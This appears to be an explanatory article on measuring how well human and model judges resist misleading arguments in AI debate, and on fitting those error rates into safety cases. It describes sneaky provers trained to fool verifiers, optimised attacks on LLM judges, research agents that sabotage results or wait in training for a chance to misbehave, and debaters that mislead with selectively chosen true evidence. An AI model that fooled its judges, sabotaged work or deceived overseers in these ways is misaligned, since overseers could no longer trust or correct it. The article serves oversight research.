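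Training rewards the verifier for scoring correct inputs above incorrect ones. It maximises log σ(*V*(correct) − *V*(incorrect)), where *V* is the verifier's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Lowering both scores by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, so training does not reward the verifier for scoring everything lower.

The verifier can still learn to judge the wrong thing. With another reward scheme, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in recognisably different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. People who practise on badly chosen examples could make the same mistake.

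### What the verifier's training did for people

Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Across about 16,000 judgements, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. Nobody had trained them or told them whether they were right. The solutions had become easier to check, so the result supports training debaters to be clear rather than training human judges.

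People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. This result comes from a flawed pilot study in which ten people saw the earliest rounds first over a month, so tiredness or learning may have affected it. If the fall is real, arguments that fool a better-trained surrogate judge are also harder for people to judge correctly. The method would then be useful for building attackers for a red-team test, but it would not protect human judges.

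Training the helpful prover to be clear made it solve fewer problems than a prover trained only to get the right answer. The method also needs problems with known answers.

### Why a trained judge needs a new attacker

Suppose ten kinds of misleading argument each fool untrained judges 40% of the time, and an attacker has found three of them. A training course teaches judges to see through those three. The old attacker's success rate falls from 40% to almost zero, but a new attacker who finds any of the other seven still succeeds 40% of the time. Retesting with the old attacker would show a large improvement, even though the training gives a developer almost no protection against debaters that adapt.

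The old arguments would probably do somewhat worse against any new judges, trained or not, so the tester should also show them to new judges who haven't taken the course.

Language-model judges show the same pattern. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack on them. One judge, PAI-Judge, would have seemed robust in a test that used only standard attacks, which had limited effect on it. But inputs that the researchers optimised and combined with long suffixes bypassed its defences.

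Kirchner and colleagues took verifiers from five successive rounds and trained new sneaky provers against each, using three different reward schemes. After the initial round, none of these provers succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of prover kept finding weaknesses until round 4. Training the verifiers had therefore made attacks harder, though a prover trained for more than 8,000 steps might still have succeeded. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses a test closer to a developer's situation, training new language models to earn rewards from each adversarially trained judge and checking for signs that they exploit it.

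### Training, attacking and measuring in turn

A developer can combine these steps into a cycle for human judges:

1. Measure how often untrained judges accept false claims and reject true ones, with one attacker defending the false claims and another attacking the true ones. An honest opponent should reply in both cases.
2. Write a training course based on the errors, and give it to new judges.
3. Build new attackers using verdicts from some of the trained judges. Any surrogate judge must also learn from these verdicts, or it will still imitate untrained people.
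4. Measure both error rates again, using other trained judges and fresh questions.
5. Improve the course and repeat, or stop.

Each round needs new judges because the developer is testing the course, and judges from earlier rounds have experience that future judges won't have. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each round from the original verifier. The developer should also test some judges several weeks after the course, in case its effects fade.

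The following invented results show why each column matters. "Previous attacker" means the one built against the judges of the round before.

| Judges | False claims accepted, previous attacker | False claims accepted, new attacker | True claims rejected, new attacker | *d*′, new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 38% | 22% | 1.1 |
| After round 1 | 9% | 31% | 24% | 1.2 |
| After round 2 | 10% | 19% | 23% | 1.6 |
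| After round 3 | 8% | 12% | 35% | 1.6 |

After round 1, judges make three-quarters fewer errors against the previous attacker, but most of the errors remain against the new one. In round 2, judges get better at telling true claims from false ones. In round 3, they again accept fewer false claims, but only because they have become more suspicious, and honest debaters now lose more than a third of the true claims they defend.

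The developer should decide before the first round when to stop. The course passes if the confidence intervals for both error rates, measured with new attackers, lie entirely below the rates the protocol tolerates. It fails if *d*′ hasn't risen for two rounds in a row or the budget has run out. The developer then takes the latest error rates with new attackers as the result. In the example, one more round without a rise in *d*′ would end the course.

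A bad course can pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly. A course that passes should therefore get one final test, with newly trained judges, another new attacker and questions that the developer has kept aside from the start.

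## What claim the results can support

A measured error rate is useful to a developer if it fits into a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe to use. A safety case begins with a claim about one system in one setting and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows where a test of human judges would fit.

### The debate safety case

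The sketch is about an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and starts again from a clean copy. The main danger considered is sabotage, such as faked results. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies the debate game allows.
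2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε while the system is in use.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Human judges matter most for claim 2. Since nobody can check the system's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of an imaginary procedure, *M*, which writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every branch. A proof should show that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*. The developer must then show separately that *M*'s answers are mostly true, and the sketch assumes good human input for this step. If the judge misreads `form[3]`, *M* misses the password leak too, however good the proof and the training are.

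The judge in the sketch is a model that imitates people, so the developer needs two error limits. If people are wrong on at most 1% of cases and the model differs from their answers on at most 1%, the model is wrong on at most 2%. A test of people supports only the first limit. The second needs a separate test on the induced distribution, because debaters trained against the model will look for cases where it is easier to fool than people are.

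Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they say the argument as a whole isn't strong with current techniques.

### Why low stakes help

A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do much damage. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano proposes first solving the easier problem of aligning AI in such settings, and argues that the main remaining difficulty there is finding a good enough training objective.

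Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and *T* the total number of decisions. In the sketch, the average loss per decision, compared with an aligned system, is at most about

ρ*k*/√*T* + ρε′,

ignoring constants, where ε′ is the share of wrong answers that well-trained debaters still give. The first term is the cost of waiting for retraining. With *k* = 100, it falls from 0.1ρ after a million decisions to 0.01ρ after 100 million. With ε′ = 1%, the second term stays at 0.01ρ however long the system runs. Continued training corrects a model that drifts away from what the judge rewards, but it can't correct the judge.

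This is why average performance on current data can be useful evidence in a low-stakes setting. The developer can estimate the current error rate from a sample of the cases now reaching the judge, retrain before many more decisions are made, and tolerate the mistakes made in the meantime. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict which arguments debaters will use next year.

The average error rate still isn't enough to support claim 4. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as if it did the worst possible harm, then ask how many errors sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 40 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 40 or more in one run is less than one in a trillion. But an agent that takes 40 bad actions in a quarter of its runs and none in the rest also averages 1%. The developer therefore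 has to measure how errors cluster within runs.

If a single error could be disastrous, retraining after the error would be too late. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, and an error in any of them could be disastrous. Keeping the chance of disaster below 1% requires an error rate of about one in ten million, and showing this by testing would take around 30 million error-free judgements. The debaters would also have to behave the same way in use as they did in the test. Buhl and colleagues accept that claims 3 and 4 fail in such a setting, partly because a model might behave well during training and wait for an opportunity to misbehave.

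### Five claims about judges

The table lists what a developer might claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judges are accurate on natural arguments | A random sample of ordinary questions and arguments with known answers | Trained debaters use different arguments |
| Judges are accurate on the induced distribution of these debaters | A sample of the cases these debaters send to the judge, with independently checked answers | Further training changes the cases |
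| Judges are accurate against attackers up to a stated effort | A red-team test with fresh judges, an honest opponent and an attacker known to be capable | A better attacker finds a new kind of argument |
| The protocol works if judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from a distribution μ, wherever the errors fall | A proof about the protocol, and a sample from μ showing that judges stay within ε | μ leaves out what the judge actually reads, or true claims lack arguments that survive the errors |
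| Judges are correct on every case | A test of every case, or knowledge of how the judge reaches answers | Nothing, within the stated class of cases |

The order is only rough, because judges who withstand every attacker in a red-team test might still fail against these particular debaters if the debaters learned a tactic in training that the attackers missed.

The fourth claim lets an average support a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a protocol tolerates errors on 1% of questions, as with the Bob rejection rule in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. If judges make no mistakes on 300 independent questions drawn from μ, their error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The theorem then holds whichever questions those errors fall on, even if an adversary chooses them. But if debaters can write freely, μ must also cover what they write, so a sample of ordinary text is not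 enough.

### Why testing can't establish the last claim

A judge who made no mistakes in a long series of tests could still err on a case that nobody tested, so a perfect record can't show that the judge is always right. Running more tests doesn't solve this. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 words, so untested cases will always remain. Random sampling can show that bad cases are rare, but because an attacker needs only one, a worst-case guarantee requires showing that there are none.

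This argument applies to a black box that accepts any input. A developer can escape it by adding structure.

One way to get a worst-case guarantee from average-case tests is to limit what the judge can see. If the protocol allows only statements of the form "`form[i]` is the *field*", with five positions and five fields, there are 25 possible statements. A tester could put each one to about 620 people, for 15,500 judgements in all. If nobody made a mistake, the tester could be 95% confident that all 25 statements have error rates below 1% among such people. This guarantee is worst-case over statements and average-case over people, and it would no longer hold if a debater added even one sentence of free text.

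Another way is to have a trusted random process choose what the judge checks, so debaters can't steer the debate towards the judge's mistakes. The developer can also replace the judge's step with a program that people can inspect, for example by running the disputed line instead of asking someone to read it. But someone still has to decide whether the program tests the right thing.

### A guarantee with rates to fill in

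*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the missing measurements explicit. A model defends a claim, and a person accepts it only after it has passed a series of checks. Anyone applying the theorem must supply three rates for each check:

- *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly;
- *c*, the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly;
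- *a*, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If the rates are the same for every check, a false claim passes all *n* checks with probability at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ, and a true claim passes them all with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

In one example, the model claims that a matrix *C* is the product of matrices *A* and *B*. The person picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes much less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so *q* is 1/2. If *a* is 0.99 and *c* is slightly higher, then with five checks a false claim passes at most 3.3% of the time and a true claim passes at least 91% of the time.

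The value of *q* comes from mathematics and the random choice of *r*, so no attacker can change it. But *c* describes a person, and its value has to hold after every possible conversation with every possible model, including one whose answers are accurate but laid out to make the check harder. If such a model reduced *c* to 0.6, the limit on false acceptance would rise from 3.3% to 17%. According to the paper, an average success rate over people, checks or tasks can't establish a value of *c*.

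A tester can measure *c* under attack, but only for the attackers in the test. If the result is below the assumed value, that value is too high. Otherwise the assumed value may still be unsafe, because an untested attacker might push *c* lower, just as a judge who passes every test can still be wrong on an untested case.

Adding a safety margin weakens the guarantee that true claims will be accepted. Suppose people do 95% of checks correctly under attack, but the developer assumes 80% to be cautious. Keeping false acceptance below 5% then takes six checks, and the theorem guarantees acceptance of a true claim only 25% of the time. Simplifying the checks, or giving people a tool that does the comparison, might raise the true value of *c* instead.

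The paper's own stress tests had no human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of them. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. These are success rates for two sets of instructions, and the researchers don't present them as values of *q* or *c*.

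### What a correct verdict leaves open

All five claims concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can also influence the judge's other beliefs. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many true pieces of evidence would prove this, and the debater chooses those that also suggest neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form an opinion about who is to blame, a question nobody debated.

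Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy for biased probabilities. The opponent may challenge a debater's average bias over the last *W* rounds as well as a large error in one round. With *W* = 10,000, the opponent can expose a steady bias about one hundredth as large as it could otherwise, though the verifier has to do more work. A debater could still pass this check by biasing its probabilities one way in odd rounds and the other way in even rounds, because opposite biases cancel in the average.

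The same gap affects the research agent. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not catch a paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), one of those colleagues, describes a model that gives a reasonable answer to every question while systematically hiding one direction of research. The developer could then be misled even if judges were right about each answer.

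A claim based on judge tests should therefore be limited to the verdict. To learn more, a tester can ask judges afterwards about matters that weren't debated, such as who neglected the bridge. The tester can then compare their answers with those of judges who saw a different set of true arguments for the same verdict.

### One claim, written twice

Suppose the test on sign-up code produced the third of the imagined outcomes, in which the attack succeeded only without an opponent. A developer might be tempted to write:

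> Human judges reliably see through dishonest arguments about code, so a system trained by debate will be honest.

This gives no error rate, attacker or type of question. It also moves from the judges' accuracy to the system's honesty, which depends on the rest of the safety case. The results support a longer statement:

> Recruited judges, given ten minutes per case, accepted the wrong answer in 6% of 600 verdicts on 200 leaf questions about sign-up code (95% confidence interval 4% to 9%). The attacker had trained against a surrogate judge and submitted the best of 64 drafts of each statement, and an honest opponent with the same resources replied. The same attacker misled judges 46% of the time when nobody replied. On the 40 questions that experts rated hard, judges were wrong 20% of the time (12% to 32%). We have not tested stronger attackers, other kinds of code, or debaters that can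 choose the question.

The longer version also gives the developer something to monitor, the share of hard questions among those reaching the judge. Judges were wrong on only 2.5% of the questions not rated hard, so a protocol that tolerates a 10% error rate stays within that tolerance until the share reaches about 43%. If the true error rate on hard questions is 32%, the limit is about 25%. The developer can stop relying on the result if the share gets too high during use. These limits hold only if the questions within each group don't become more misleading.

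The statement also needs an expiry date. Recchia and colleagues argue that earlier studies of oversight probably looked successful partly because the human judges had knowledge that the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so the developer should repeat the test whenever the debaters or the judges change.

### Should developers rely on bounded claims?

One argument for doing so is that the alternatives have limits. Pfau points out that tests alone can't cover every case in advance, and that proving a model safe on any input seems hard. A theorem with stated conditions, plus evidence that they hold, is a compromise between the two. Buhl and colleagues add that early systems of roughly human ability, used under careful conditions, might be low-stakes and still do the research needed to make later ones safe. They also suggest that people may make fewer errors where the consequences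 are severe, but an attacker would look for the severe cases where people still err, and Buhl and colleagues are far from confident that the lower error rate will be enough.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* provides much of the case against, and three of its four authors also wrote the safety case sketch. The paper considers research agents whose work feeds into an overall assessment of whether the next system is safe. Each action such an agent takes may be low-stakes, even though people use its papers to make a high-stakes decision. A developer can discard a bad experiment, but an overconfident assessment could lead the developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

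Combining several bounded claims doesn't necessarily solve this, because they may share a flaw. Suppose a safety argument fails only if three pieces of evidence are all wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the argument has a 0.1% chance of failing. But if all three pieces depend on the same surrogate judge, and that judge has a 5% chance of missing a human weakness that would invalidate them all, the argument has at least a 5% chance of failing.

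Some leaf questions also have no answer key. Experts must use judgement to decide how relevant an experiment is to whether the next system will deceive its developers, and they may disagree. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says that breaking a task down is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but that it's an open question whether they are in this kind of research. Until someone can measure errors on these questions, an error rate from sign-up code doesn't apply to them.

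The objections are strongest when a single judgement decides something irreversible. Bounded claims are a reasonable basis for letting an agent run experiments that people can check, repeat or throw away. To justify releasing a more capable system, the developer also needs evidence that would hold even if these judges shared a blind spot.
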